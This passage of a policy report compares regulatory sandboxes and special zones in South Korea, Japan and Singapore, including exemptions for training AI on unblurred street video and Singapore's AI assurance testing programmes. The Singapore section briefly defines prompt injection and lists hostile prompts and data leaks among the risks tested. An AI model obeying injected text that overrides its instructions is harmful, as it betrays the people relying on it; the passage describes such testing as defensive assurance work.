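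Many exemptions have led to reform. Lim, in *Ministry of Science and ICT Approves 156 Projects Following ICT Regulatory Sandbox*, reports that the scheme had approved 156 projects by September 2022, and that 57 of them had led ministries to revise 33 regulations. These 57 include app-based taxi meters and kitchens shared by several food businesses. Reform following more than a third of projects is a good result for a scheme less than four years old. The rules for the other 99 had not changed by then, though some of those projects had only recently been approved.

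Since then, the sandbox has relied more heavily on demonstration exemptions, which carry a weaker duty to reform the law than temporary permits do. By October 2024 it had granted 177 exemptions and 69 permits, increases of 80 and 10 over two years. Yun (2026) points out in *Care Robots*, an article in 이데일리, that no ministry has to finish revising the law before a demonstration exemption runs out.

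### The fast track and the planned sandbox

When one firm has an exemption, its competitors usually want one too. The government has handled such requests more quickly since 2019, and an amendment in force since April 2025 gave the practice a firmer legal basis. If a product is substantially the same as one the committee has already approved, the ministries have 15 days to review it instead of 30, and a smaller special committee decides.

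The amendment also protects officials who act proactively on sandbox applications. According to a note by Shin & Kim, they cannot be disciplined for doing so unless they commit intentional misconduct or gross negligence, and the ministry can reward good work with money or a commendation. These measures address officials' reluctance to approve new products, but they don't give a ministry that opposes a product on principle any reason to change its position.

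In the planned sandbox, officials choose a rule or a field to examine and then recruit firms to run trials, whereas under the ordinary procedure the government waits for a firm to bring it a problem. The government piloted the planned sandbox in March 2024 in the ICT and industrial products sandboxes. On 28 June, the science ministry announced that it would look for AI projects of this kind. The government extended the approach to all eight sandboxes that November, with a survey of every ministry twice a year to find topics, according to Asia Economy's *Government Officially Launches 'Planning-Type Regulatory Sandbox' for Task Discovery*.

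Two earlier projects served as models for the planned sandbox: an online wholesale market for farm produce and an electronic notarisation system based on blockchain. In each, the science ministry worked with the ministry responsible for the field. The main advantage of the planned sandbox is that a ministry that has asked for a trial is more likely to act on the result. But ministries are unlikely to propose trials that suspend the rules they most want to keep. Start-ups have no reason to protect those rules, so the planned sandbox can supplement applications from firms but not replace them.

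### Training AI on unblurred street video

Developers of self-driving cars and delivery robots train their systems on video from real streets that shows pedestrians' faces and number plates, which are personal information. South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act relies heavily on consent, and a robot's operator cannot ask everyone who walks past the camera. Blurring the faces avoids the problem but removes useful details, such as whether a pedestrian about to cross has looked towards the vehicle.

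Yun reports that the ride-hailing company Kakao Mobility and the food delivery company Woowa Brothers could train AI on the original footage, without first disguising the identities of the people in it, only after they received special exemptions through the sandbox. Yun does not list the conditions attached to the two projects. The sandbox's general rules include a time limit, supervision and compulsory insurance, and the committee must consider whether the firm will protect personal information.

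Those general rules suit physical trials better than AI training. A trial of wireless chargers ends when the firm switches them off, but a driving system retains what it learned from video footage after the exemption expires, even if the firm deletes the videos. The people filmed also have little say in this. A Japanese demonstration plan would have to explain how they will consent, which is hard to imagine for a street full of pedestrians. A South Korean exemption can remove the need for consent, so the pedestrians depend on the regulator to set and enforce good safeguards.

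The government wants to make this kind of training possible without a sandbox. *South Korea Trends and Developments* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an amendment to the data protection law that the Personal Information Protection Commission, the data regulator, aims to have approved by the end of 2026. The amendment would let firms train AI on personal data that still contain identifying details if the use serves a verified public interest or social benefit, is reviewed in advance, and keeps all processing in a secure, isolated cloud environment.

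Yun's article of 1 September could be read to mean that the change was already law, but the lawyers describe it as pending in their more detailed account. If the change passes, a firm will still need a review before it starts using street video, but its permission will rest on a permanent law instead of an exemption that expires. In the meantime, the commission offers a quicker procedure for data exemptions and decides within 30 days, or 15 if the technology closely resembles an earlier case.

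### Fewer applications, and 12 unexplained projects

Use of the ICT sandbox has fallen sharply. These are the science ministry and industry figures that Yun reports:

| | 2024 | 2025 | To July 2025 | To July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applications | 110 | 67 | 47 | 33 |
| New applications for demonstration exemptions | – | – | 32 | 19 |
| Designations (permits and exemptions granted) | 51 | 45 | – | 8 |

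Designations held up fairly well in 2025, then fell sharply in 2026. The committee had made eight by July, compared with about 26 if it had kept to its average pace of 2025. Applications fell by only 30 per cent over the same months, so they cannot fully explain the drop. Timing may explain part of it, because the committee approves projects in batches. It met roughly every two months between February 2019 and October 2024, 37 times in all, and one large meeting in the autumn could narrow the gap.

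Yun contrasts the fall with growing demand for changes to AI rules, citing 12 "new projects" by July 2026, 11 of them on AI, against four a year earlier. Yun does not define these projects. They cannot all be permits or exemptions granted in 2026, because there were only eight of those, and they are fewer than the 19 new applications for demonstration exemptions. They may be applications for products with no precedent in the sandbox, or topics that officials identified for the planned sandbox.

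The figure is weak evidence of a surge, because eight more projects in a year could come from a few active firms or one ministry's survey. It does suggest that AI makes up a large share of the sandbox's new projects, while the sandbox as a whole is shrinking.

A smaller caseload can also be a good sign, because firms stop applying once the general rule has changed. In April 2026, for example, financial authorities allowed banks to use certain cloud software on office computers without a sandbox exemption. The conditions include a security check of the software and a ban on using it for sensitive personal data, according to Choi and colleagues. That reform reduced the need for exemptions in finance, but Yun describes no reform on that scale in the ICT sandbox.

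### Where applications get stuck

Critics largely blame the division of the system among ministries. In 2022 there were six sandboxes under five ministries, and there are now eight under six. An AI product often falls under several ministries. One start-up applied in May 2026 to test an AI care robot and was still in preliminary consultation four months later, while officials considered whether the robot was a medical device or a welfare device for daily living. They also had to agree on AI safety and data protection. Lee Won-woo, who directs a centre for public interest and industrial law at Seoul National University, told 이데일리 in *“규제샌드박스 ‘부처 핑퐁’ 막자”* (2026) that ministries pass such applicants back and forth, each saying the case is not theirs.

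Much of this happens before the 30-day limit applies. Firms first consult the National IT Industry Promotion Agency, which handles applications, and may have to add documents or wait while the agency asks ministries for their views. Disagreements among ministries delayed KT's plan for a local telephone service over its mobile network by more than a year, and it was approved only in May 2026. Japan's scheme also sets no time limit for this early stage.

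Another complaint is that the sandbox repeatedly grants exemptions for the same kinds of service. Yun cites urban storage and electronic voting at the general meetings of redevelopment projects. The criticism is only partly fair. Exempting only the first firm would give it a monopoly, so later firms should get the same terms. But a ministry that has approved the same idea several times probably has enough evidence to change the rule for everyone, and each further exemption lets it delay doing so.

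Some businesses stay in the sandbox for years because permanent legislation is late. Home-sharing is more than a decade old as an industry and still operates under demonstration exemptions. In finance, Lucentblock, a platform for buying small shares in buildings, needed an extension of its 2021 exemption while it waited for permanent rules.

All this explains why a firm might find the sandbox slow and risky, but it is a weak explanation for the fall in use after 2024. Eight sandboxes already existed in November 2024, long consultations were not new, and the faster procedure for similar products should have helped from April 2025. Firms may have become discouraged as they watched others wait, but the figures alone cannot show that.

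### The one-stop centre

On 20 August 2026, Prime Minister Han Seong-sook promised to make the revision of laws mandatory and to set up a one-stop support centre under the Prime Minister's Office for all the sandboxes. An official in that office said firms complained that they did not even know where to apply. Mandatory revision could matter more than the centre, because it would close the gaps left by the 2021 and 2022 amendments if it covered demonstration exemptions, and statutes as well as regulations.

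South Korea has tried a single point of application before. In May 2020, the Korea Chamber of Commerce and Industry opened a support centre that takes applications for several of the sandboxes and helps firms with legal advice, paperwork and talks with ministries. Firms that applied to the wrong agency could also have their case forwarded to the right one. By February 2022 the centre had helped 148 projects gain approval, according to the white paper. But it had no power to settle disagreements between ministries, and six years after it opened, firms make the same complaint. Lee Won-woo thinks that merging the application desks means little unless someone has the authority to settle disputes during the review. He also thinks that the real solution is to let firms do whatever the law does not forbid.

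*ICT 규제샌드박스 규제 신속 확인 서비스 개시* (안, 2026) reports that from 25 August the science ministry offered up to 300 firms a generative AI tool that searches for the rules and licences relevant to a new product. The tool is a legal search service, although its name is almost the same as that of rapid confirmation. A firm that wants an answer from the responsible ministry still has to ask for one.

The government's next large package, announced on 23 October, included a new committee on rules that affect start-ups. 이 (2026), in *스타트업 발목 잡는 규제 '정리반' 뜬다*, reported on 27 November that a body with this task had begun work. It is meant to find rules that keep start-ups out of new industries and to settle differences between ministries. That is closer to what Lee asked for than a single application desk would be, but the body is advisory. It can examine a dispute and propose a solution, which the ministries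 can refuse.

*초광역특구에 규제특례 320개…로봇·자율차·바이오 규제 푼다* (김, 2026) describes the October package in detail but does not mention the one-stop centre. The package would shorten sandbox reviews and make trial periods more flexible, but only inside a new kind of special zone, under a law that parliament had not yet passed.

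## Rules relaxed in one place: special zones in South Korea and Japan

South Korea also relaxes rules by area. In a special zone, specific firms may carry out specific activities that the law restricts elsewhere. Trials must stay within the zone, among other limits. The main scheme, the "regulation-free special zone", began in April 2019 under the Ministry of SMEs and Startups and, despite its name, suspends only certain rules. Japan has a narrower scheme for self-driving vehicles and drones.

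### Who proposes a zone and who designates it

A provincial governor or big-city mayor draws up a plan that sets out the zone's location and area, the industry to promote, the firms that will take part and the exemptions they need. Regions in and around Seoul cannot apply. Firms can suggest a plan, and the governor must accept it unless there is a special reason not to, according to Shin & Kim's *한국형 규제 샌드박스 3법 (1)* (2018). Since August 2024, smaller cities, counties and districts have also been able to apply.

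The SMEs minister designates the zone after the other ministries have commented and a committee chaired by the prime minister has voted. Lim Hyun Jung and Lee Seo Hee (2025) find in *Toward Regulatory Decentralization* that local governments can propose but not decide. If a firm later wants to change the terms of its exemption, the governor can comment on the request and choose whether to forward it, but a committee under the SMEs minister decides.

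Zones offer the same rapid confirmation, temporary permits and demonstration exemptions as the project sandboxes. Local governments can also choose from 203 exemptions already written into the law, such as reserved airspace for drone tests. Lim and Lee cite a 2022 study which found that most of these exemptions, which then numbered 123, predated the zones and often had nothing to do with new technology. Local governments tended to pick uncontroversial ones because that made designation easier.

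Firms normally join before the zone exists because the plan has to name them. Sejong City invited firms to join a proposed zone for AI and medical data. It planned to select them in December 2025, before a final government decision by April 2026. The city warned that the ministry might still drop a firm during its review, and that selection did not guarantee funding.

### How long exemptions last and what follows

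A demonstration exemption lasts up to four years and a temporary permit up to three, and each can be extended by two years. According to Asia Economy's *Regulatory Free Zones Expanded to Basic Local Governments*, the government raised the maximum for both, including extensions, from four years because large projects and fields such as medicine needed longer observation.

If a trial shows that a product is safe, the ministry responsible for the relevant rule must submit a plan to revise that rule. If the revision is late, the zone committee can only recommend that the ministry hurry. A temporary permit can let a business keep operating in the meantime. In July 2025, the committee dealt with a batch of exemptions through three completed rule changes and four temporary permits, according to Financial News' *Completion of 3 Regulatory Improvements and 4 Temporary Permits* (2025).

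The SMEs minister can also close a zone that performs badly. The zone's exemptions then normally end, but the minister can keep them in force if ending them would be impractical or pointless.

In December 2025, South Korea's cabinet approved an amendment that lets authorities demand reports and data even after a zone expires. Asia Economy's *Easing the Burden of Demonstration Projects in Regulatory Free Zones* reports that ministries must now also show that any condition they want to impose on a firm is necessary and appropriate. Some ministries had asked for so many safety conditions that firms delayed or cancelled their trials.

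### Compensation for people harmed in trials

The liability rules resemble those of the ICT sandbox, except that instead of taking out insurance, a firm can agree with the governor on another way to pay compensation. Shin & Kim describe a duty to compensate users, so a pedestrian hit by a delivery robot might have to rely on ordinary law.

The December 2025 amendment bars anyone, including creditors, from seizing compensation for personal injury or the right to claim it. It also bars the injured person from signing away that right.

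The R&D special zones, research clusters that the science ministry runs under a separate law from 2005, received similar protection in 2026. DigitalToday reports that the amendment to that law clarifies the right to compensation for personal harm and bans the seizure or transfer of compensation paid into designated accounts. These changes help people who already have a valid claim, but they don't make it easier to show that an AI system caused the injury, which may be the harder problem.

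The science ministry approves trials in the R&D zones one technology at a time, whereas a regulation-free zone is built around a local government's plan for an industry. The ministry has approved 37 demonstration exemptions since 2021 and has used rapid confirmation to settle which rules apply to 59 technologies since 2023. A temporary permit in the R&D zones let a manufacturer supply explosives for private space rockets and led to changes in the law.

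### Global innovation zones

The global innovation zones, which date from December 2023, are for firms that want to export. Lim and Lee treat them as an extension of the regulation-free zones. According to Asia Economy's *Global Innovation Zone, Comprehensive Negative Regulation Applied*, the government promised "comprehensive negative" regulation in the zones, under which firms may do whatever the law does not forbid, and gave notice that it would amend a decree to provide for this.

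The change may be smaller than it sounds. The English version of the zone law listed under the Ministry of SMEs and Startups (2018) already had an article headed "Principle of Prior Permission and Ex-Post Regulation". The government also still grants specific exemptions, and in June 2026 it announced 13 for a group of four regulation-free zones and three global innovation zones. A firm whose product the law expressly bans still needs an exemption, because a permissive default does not help it.

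Some of the testing takes place abroad. Asia Economy's *KOSME Establishes U.S. Demonstration Hub for Global Innovation Regulatory Free Zone* reports that a South Korean agency for small firms and two partner organisations set up a test base in Boston for a project on AI robots. South Korean ministers cannot relax American rules, and the boundary of a zone in South Korea does not protect people in Boston.

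### How many zones there are, and how many involve AI

The June 2026 designations brought the total to 56 zones and 149 exemptions, according to *South Korea designates 7 new regulatory-free zones to fast-track hydrogen, medical cannabis* (Boo, 2026). This appears to be a running total since 2019, which would include closed zones. By early 2024, for example, the government had designated 34 zones, of which 28 were operating. Two more zones, with 12 exemptions, followed on 1 September 2026, which would bring the totals to 58 and 161.

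These totals do not show how many zones involve AI, but the zones' subjects suggest that a minority do. Moon's *'Regulatory Free Zone' 1 Year* lists self-driving vehicles in Sejong and digital healthcare in Gangwon among the first seven, alongside others such as blockchain in Busan and battery recycling in North Gyeongsang. The seven from June 2026 cover hydrogen power, medical cannabis, fuel from waste plastic, veterinary medicines and three kinds of electric vehicle or vessel. One of the two September zones tests self-steering farm machinery, and the other tests self-steering leisure boats.

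Sejong's medical data zone and North Chungcheong Province's proposed zone for AI and biotechnology in ageing both had "AI" in their names. Neither is among the nine zones the government designated in June and September.

### Daegu's mobile robots

The zone for mobile collaborative robots in Daegu, a city in south-eastern South Korea, led to a new national standard. A collaborative robot works next to people, for example by handing them tools, and a mobile one also moves around the factory. Because there had been no clear safety standard for the mobile kind, factories had to fence the robots off or give them a separate area, so they could not work next to people.

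The zone committee approved the plan in July 2020 with 18 participating organisations, according to Park's *Daegu City Designated as Free Zone for 'Mobile Collaborative Robots'*. Firms tried the robots in various manufacturing settings, and Aju Business Daily reported that the trials would continue until 2024. On 1 November 2024, more than four years after the plan was approved, a Korean Industrial Standard on the safety of these robots took effect for industrial sites.

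The government said the trials had verified the robots' safety. But the announcement, as reported in Asia Economy's *The Path to Commercialization of Mobile Collaborative Robots Opened* (2024), does not give the number of robots, hours of operation or accidents. Without those figures, an outsider cannot tell whether the robots were safe or had not run long enough for anyone to get hurt.

The published results are mostly economic. Participating firms reported an average productivity gain of 9.3 per cent. From 2021 to 2023, the zone attracted more than 150 billion won of investment and created 216 jobs. The forecast when the zone was designated was 684 jobs, though it may have covered a longer period or counted jobs at suppliers.

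### Regional development or rule-making

Critics say that, across the scheme, zones serve regional development more than rule-making. The government is open about its regional aims. Herald Business reports that the ministry wants to move research and investment out of the Seoul area, and the foreword to the 2022 white paper on sandboxes credits the zones with reviving local economies. Local governments therefore compete for them. Asia Economy's *Negative Regulation Yields Tens of Trillions in Benefits* (2023) describes one local government that formed an advisory committee of about 20 people to plan its bid for a global innovation zone, and others that sent the ministry more than ten proposals.

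The regional aim limits what regulators can learn. Because the capital area cannot apply, companies cannot use a zone to test self-driving cars in Seoul's traffic or medical AI systems in its hospitals. Regulators may also learn little about the rest of the country from a trial in one region.

The ministry's best reply is that trials in the zones had led to 62 revised laws and regulations by May 2026. This is strong evidence that the zones change rules, but it is not a success rate, because an exemption may require several revisions or none.

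The government accepts part of the criticism. It created the two September zones, each spanning several regions, after critics said results from one region rarely become national standards. Financial News' *Government designates first interregional regulatory free zones for smart farming* (2026) reports that officials will now agree on the direction of legal reform when they designate a zone, and that experts will review any rules still unresolved after the trials.

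Medical cannabis is an example of why this is needed. The South Korean government designated a zone for it in Andong in 2020. In June 2026, industrial use of cannabis was still illegal in the rest of the country, and the government responded by letting firms in Andong test a wider range of substances.

By contrast, in April 2026 the government proposed much larger "mega special zones" for robotics, self-driving vehicles, biotechnology and renewable energy. Asia Economy's *Easing Regulations and Boosting Investment* reports that the government would also judge regulatory reform less by the number of rules relaxed and more by results such as regional growth. Neither is a good measure of whether a trial taught regulators anything about safety.

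### Japan's regional sandboxes

Japan's regional sandbox operates only inside the National Strategic Special Zones, areas where the government tries out reforms. It covers self-driving vehicles, drones and the radio links they use. Unlike the project-based sandbox, which mostly fits trials within existing law, it rests on exemptions that parliament has already written into statute. The Cabinet Office's *地域限定型 規制のサンドボックス制度* (2021), a guide for applicants, describes three kinds of relief:

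- Some vehicle safety standards do not apply, so a car can have no steering wheel or pedals, and the firm counts as having a permit to use the road.
- A drone operator counts as having permission for the airspace and the type of flight, such as flying at night or out of sight.
- The communications minister quickly issues an experimental radio licence.

To obtain this relief, the firm writes a joint plan with the national government and the local authority, which the prime minister certifies. A committee of experts with no financial ties to the firm then monitors the trial. Ministries can still inspect the trial or order it to stop.

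Firms seem to have used the regional scheme very little, if at all. The guide lists no certified trial among its examples. By June 2021, four places (Tokyo, Chiba, Okinawa and Senboku) had approved subcommittees to prepare trials. *Japan's Regulatory Sandbox* (Okada, 2023) gives the number of approvals under Japan's project-based, grey-zone and new-business schemes, but not under the regional one. The Cabinet Office's January 2026 list of zone reforms does not mention the regional scheme.

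One likely reason is that it saves them little work. A firm does not need a road permit from the police, but the local police chief must consent to the plan and can attach conditions. The transport minister has the same power over drone flights. Ordinary permits were also workable. In 2020 and 2021, self-driving vehicles carried passengers in Eiheiji and Sakai, two towns outside the special zones.

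The zones may be more useful as a way for cities to request national reforms. Their new proposals rose from 50 to 123 in the year to March 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's July 2026 evaluation. Sendai and Kitakyushu, for example, had asked for clearer rules on walking robots. Takaichi promised these rules in June, and the government plans to provide them by the end of 2026.

### What a boundary can contain

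A geographic limit works best for physical machines. A robot that stays in one factory can injure only the people there, and inspectors know where to find it. Japan requires both a drone's flight path and its remote operator to be inside the zone, so the same local authorities can reach both. Singapore also restricts where driverless vehicles may run. A boundary limits how many people are exposed, but it does not make an accident inside the zone less serious, and residents may never have agreed to take part.

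Software is much harder to confine to a zone. Sejong's proposed zone included a biobank built from personal medical data. A firm that trained an AI model on such data could run it anywhere, and could keep using it after the exemption ended, as firms could with the driving systems trained on street video. The new power to demand reports after a zone expires would at least help regulators trace such a model.

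A hospital chatbot raises a similar problem. Its servers may be in another region, and patients can use it while travelling. The firm could restrict it to patients of certain hospitals, but that would limit the trial by user rather than by place, and the zone's boundary would add almost no further limit.

A special zone can confine a self-driving vehicle or robot, but the company may run the same software in machines elsewhere. If a trial in the zone reveals a fault, a regulator has to find out where else that software is in use, and may have no power to stop it there.

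## Singapore: relaxed licences and AI testing programmes

Because Singapore is a single city, its authorities limit most trials by the terms of a permission rather than by zone. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator, relaxes licensing requirements for individual firms. The Land Transport Authority (LTA) authorises each driverless vehicle trial separately. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates telecoms and media and promotes the digital industry, runs most of the AI testing programmes. Firms in these programmes must still obey the same laws as before.

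### The fintech sandbox of 2016

According to MAS's *FinTech Regulatory Sandbox Guidelines* (2016), a financial firm in Singapore can launch a new product without seeking approval if it has done its due diligence and breaks no rule. The sandbox is for firms that cannot tell whether their product complies, or that are too new to meet the requirements for a licence.

To enter the sandbox, a firm must show that its product uses new technology, or uses existing technology in a new way, and that it solves a problem or benefits consumers or the industry. The firm must already have tested the product in a laboratory setting. It must also intend, and be able, to offer the product more widely in Singapore after the trial, a requirement that has more to do with economic policy than with safety. If exceptional reasons prevent this, MAS expects the firm to contribute to Singapore in some other way, for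 example by continuing to develop the product there.

The application must also state what the firm will test in the trial, what would count as success, how many and what type of customers it will admit, how large transactions may be, and how it will wind the service down if it fails. The firm estimates the largest loss the trial could cause, including any knock-on effects. Customers must confirm that they have read and understood the risks.

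MAS decides case by case which requirements to relax, but it gives examples of what it will and will not consider:

| MAS may relax | MAS intends to keep |
|---|---|
| Minimum capital, liquid assets, solvency and credit rating | Confidentiality of customer information |
| Management experience, board composition, track record and reputation | Honesty and integrity of the people in charge |
| Licence fees | Rules on handling customers' money and assets |
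| MAS guidelines, such as those on technology risk and outsourcing | Rules against money laundering and terrorist financing |

For a start-up, most of this division makes sense. A trial with a few hundred customers and a cap on transactions cannot lose much money, so capital matters less than it would for a bank, but a dishonest manager can harm customers even in a small trial. Relaxing the guidelines on technology risk is harder to justify. If the product is an AI system that gives financial advice, the main danger is a fault in the technology, and the firm may well rent its foundation model from another company. MAS can keep both sets of guidelines in force for such a product, but its list does not require it to.

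MAS aims to tell applicants within 21 working days whether their proposal might suit the sandbox. The full assessment has no deadline, and the trial has no standard length. A firm that wants to extend its trial must apply at least a month before it ends.

A firm in the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) sandbox must give a month's notice of any material change to its product, but it can keep running the existing version while MAS considers the request. A firm replacing its foundation model, for example, could keep serving customers with the old one until MAS replied. This suits AI products better than the Japanese procedure, which requires a new certification.

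The relief ends when the trial does. The firm may expand only if it and MAS both think the trial achieved its purpose. It must also meet every ordinary requirement. The guidelines do not commit MAS to changing any rule afterwards, whereas South Korean law obliges ministries to revise the rules that made a temporary permit necessary. The Singaporean scheme therefore works best for a firm that can eventually qualify for an existing licence, for example by raising more capital. A firm whose product fits no existing licence would still depend on MAS choosing to write new rules.

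### Sandbox Express and Sandbox Plus

Negotiating separate terms for every firm takes time, so in August 2019 MAS added a faster version of its sandbox with fixed terms. MAS's *Sandbox Express Guidelines* (2019), as updated in January 2020, cover insurance broking and running an organised market such as an exchange. MAS judged that it understood the risks of these activities well enough to contain them with standard limits. It dropped a third activity, sending money abroad, when a new payments law replaced the old one.

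For Sandbox Express, MAS asks only whether the firm's owners and managers are fit and proper, and whether the product is technologically innovative and useful. It aims to decide within 21 days, and moves complicated cases to the ordinary sandbox. A trial can last nine months. MAS first proposed six months and added three to allow for delays, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS launches Sandbox Express for faster market testing of innovative financial services*.

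Customers give up some protection in return for speed. The firm must tell them in writing that it is exempt from some of the usual rules, that the service may stop during the trial, and that they cannot take a complaint to the national dispute centre for financial services. If the firm is exempt from licensing altogether, it must also tell them that MAS does not supervise it. The firm reports to MAS every two months, listing the problems it has met and what it did about each.

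BondEvalue, which runs an exchange for fractions of bonds, tested its platform in Sandbox Express with real money and real clients. Its chief executive, Rahul Banerjee, credits the fixed terms with giving the company a clear and shorter path to a licence in EDB's *BondEvalue*, an article from the government's Economic Development Board. His account shows the scheme at its best, because his firm succeeded and the board's job is to attract investment.

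The third version, Sandbox Plus, took effect in January 2022. Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Enhances FinTech Regulatory Sandbox With Sandbox Plus* (2021) reproduces the announcement. MAS would admit early adopters of a technology as well as the first firm to use it. First movers could use their sandbox application to request a grant of up to S$500,000, covering half their costs. Eligible firms would also get introductions to investors.

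By October 2025, MAS had approved no applicants for Sandbox Plus. Gan Kim Yong, the deputy prime minister and chairman of MAS, explained in Mondo Visione's *Written Reply To Singapore Parliamentary Question* (2025) that most applications relied on technologies and solutions that already existed in Singapore. This reason is strange, because MAS had opened the scheme to early adopters so that a product did not have to be the first of its kind. Perhaps the grant attracted firms whose products were already common, or MAS applied the wider test more strictly than it had announced.

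According to Gan's reply, MAS had accepted 19 firms into the sandbox in total, and 15 of them had left with a full licence. One of the 15 later ceased operations. The median wait from application to answer was about three months, including the time firms took to reply to questions.

Four in five is a high success rate, though MAS admits only firms that it thinks can go on to operate in Singapore. Nineteen firms in nine years is very few compared with the 153 that the FCA (2026) accepted in its first six cohorts, between 2016 and 2020. This is partly because Britain has a larger market and partly because many applicants in Singapore turn out not to need a sandbox. In an early update reported by OpenGov Asia, the minister Ong Ye Kung said that MAS had received more than 30 applications and had told half the applicants to go ahead without a sandbox. Gan gave the same reason for some later refusals.

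Those firms benefited from learning that they needed no permission. Japan provides this sort of answer through its grey-zone scheme.

### Driverless vehicles

The *Road Traffic (Autonomous Motor Vehicles) Rules 2017* (Singapore Statutes Online, 2017), in force since 24 August 2017, forbid anyone to run a vehicle on a road in Singapore with its self-driving system switched on unless LTA has authorised it as a trial or a "special use". For vehicles not registered under the Road Traffic Act, the authorised operator is exempt from several of the Act's provisions.

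An applicant for a trial describes its aims, the vehicles, the self-driving system and any modifications, and supplies documents stating that the vehicle is safe for the purpose. LTA can attach any conditions it chooses, such as limiting the trial to an area, requiring a safety driver in the seat or a safety operator monitoring the vehicle, or banning passengers or fares. It can change these conditions after giving the operator at least 14 days to object. It can also stop a trial that it thinks is no longer in the public interest.

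Before starting, the operator must have liability insurance. If it cannot find an insurer after reasonable efforts, LTA may instead accept a deposit of at least S$1.5 million, which it can use to pay for deaths, injuries and damage. The deposit covers harm to anyone, so a pedestrian has the same access to it as a passenger. South Korea's special zones, by contrast, give users a clearer claim than passers-by.

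The reporting duties are unusually detailed. Each vehicle carries a recorder that logs its position and speed at least twice a second, along with sensor data, video from inside and outside, and each time a human overrides the system. The operator may not edit the data and must keep them for at least three years. LTA can ask for a copy or a live feed and order tests of the vehicle. Operators must report malfunctions of the self-driving system as well as accidents, so LTA can learn from failures that hurt nobody.

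A vehicle must pass a closed-site test, known in the industry as "Milestone One", before it goes on public roads. At a research centre in the Boon Lay area, the vehicle has to stop for stationary and moving obstacles, steer around them while obeying traffic rules, and make emergency stops (Lee, 2025, *The Straits Times*). The taxi company ComfortDelGro received LTA's approval in December 2025 to move its vehicles from the test site to the roads of Punggol, a residential district.

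Trials of self-driving vehicles have gone furthest in Punggol. According to the Ministry of Transport's *Automated & autonomous vehicles*, shuttles have run on fixed routes there since September 2025 and have been open to the public since April 2026. The ministry also planned to try self-driving buses on two public routes, in Marina Bay and one-north, by the end of 2026, and is considering other areas. Autonomous Vehicle International reports that one of the Punggol services, run by the ride-hailing company Grab with the Chinese developer WeRide, had 11 vehicles for two routes.

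Before passengers got on, the shuttles had driven more than 10,000 kilometres in mapping and familiarisation runs without a safety incident, according to Tech Edition's *First self-driving shuttle route in Punggol to open by March 2026*. This is weak evidence of safety. If incidents happen independently and at a constant rate, 10,000 kilometres without one rules out, with 95 per cent confidence, only rates higher than about one every 3,300 kilometres. Ruling out rare but serious accidents would take far more driving than a fleet of this size can do in a few months.

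Robots on footpaths come under a different law, the Active Mobility Act. LTA's *Autonomous Vehicles* explains that the Act treats them as motor vehicles and bans them from public paths, but that the transport minister can grant an exemption order with safety conditions.

### From a toolkit to a testing programme

The AI testing programmes grew out of AI Verify, a set of software tests and process checks that IMDA released for an international pilot in May 2022. Companies use it to measure their own systems against 11 principles, such as fairness, safety and transparency. IMDA's *About artificial intelligence (AI)* states that AI Verify works on conventional models that classify or predict, but cannot test large language models, the kind behind chatbots. In 2023, Singapore extended its testing work to generative AI with the Generative AI Evaluation Sandbox.

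In February 2025, IMDA and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, began the Global AI Assurance Pilot. By May they had paired 17 organisations deploying AI with 16 specialist testing firms from around the world. They turned the pilot into a standing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, on 7 July 2025. Techgoondu's *Singapore expands AI assurance pilot to test AI agents, prompt injections* (2025) reports that the sandbox also covered AI agents, data leaks and prompt injection, in which someone feeds an AI system text that makes it ignore its instructions.

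AI Verify Foundation's *Real applications. Real testing. Real trust. Real impact* (2026) reports a total of 30 applications by May 2026, from 14 sectors and 12 geographies. The latest group had 13. The total probably includes the 17 from the pilot, which would mean the sandbox itself had completed 13 tests in its first ten months.

The 13 include a legal research tool for the Singapore Academy of Law, an accounting product that uses AI agents, a voice program that trains medical students to show empathy, and a chatbot that gives children and teenagers early emotional support. The Thai company KBTG had its internal chatbot tested in Thai, English, a mixture of the two, and Thai written in Roman letters. Several of these, such as the children's chatbot, could do real harm if they failed.

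IMDA also uses the word "sandbox" for other kinds of programme. Its GenAI Sandbox for SMEs gives small firms a subsidy to try ready-made AI tools for marketing, sales and customer service for three months. The programme aims to get more firms using AI and doesn't relax any rules for them.

### How an application gets tested

IMDA's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025), the programme's own overview, limits entry to applications that use a large language model or a model that handles several kinds of input, with some exceptions for older image, video and voice systems. The application must already be in use or moving towards use. The test must also teach IMDA and the foundation something new, for example by covering a new type of application or risk, or an industry that was not in the pilot.

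The foundation tries to match each applicant with a tester. The two then run the tests on their own systems, because the programme doesn't provide a computing environment and IMDA staff don't do any testing. An engagement lasts up to three months, according to the OECD's entry on the programme, *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). IMDA's guidance is free, but the tester may charge a fee. When IMDA wrote the overview, it was still arranging to pay part of such fees, with preference for tests conducted in Singapore.

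The tests start from IMDA's Starter Kit, a voluntary guide with software tools. The version in use when the sandbox opened covers hallucination (invented answers), undesirable content, data leaks and hostile prompts. The pair can add other risks relevant to their case, such as unfair treatment of customers or too little human supervision.

Afterwards the pair publish a case study in a set format. It covers how the application works, which foundation model it uses and whether anyone retrained that model, which risks they considered, how they tested and measured those risks, how they defined a good result, what went wrong, and how much work it took.

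Changi General Hospital's chatbot, for example, lets doctors in the early years of specialist training look up guidelines on diagnosis, treatment and doses from SingHealth, a public healthcare group. A firm called Guardrails AI tested it. The worst hallucination for a product like this would probably be a wrong dose.

The tester writes questions whose answers are in the guidelines, varying the wording as busy doctors would. It also includes questions that the guidelines do not cover, to which the chatbot should reply that it does not have the answer. The tester then measures the share of answers that agree with the guidelines. Because there are thousands of answers to mark, it may use another AI model to mark them, but it then has to check a sample of the model's marks against those of experienced doctors.

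The threshold is the hardest choice because an average of 98 per cent could be excellent or unacceptable, depending on whether the other 2 per cent are incomplete references or tenfold overdoses. The hospital would need a separate, much stricter limit for dangerous errors and enough test questions to measure such rare events. IMDA's overview mentions difficulty generating adequate test data as a problem participants might report.

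### Confidential results and absent regulators

IMDA made four choices that limit what the authorities can learn. The sandbox tests applications, not the foundation models underneath, so it is not designed to find dangerous capabilities in those models. Only the deployer and the tester see the results, unless one of them asks to share them with IMDA and IMDA agrees. Sector regulators, such as those for health or finance, may take part or observe, but a participant can keep them out. A regulator that does take part is not expected to give the firm any certainty about how the law applies.

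| Scheme | Legal relief | Length | What the authority receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAS sandbox | Requirements that MAS relaxes case by case | Agreed case by case | Progress reports on an agreed schedule |
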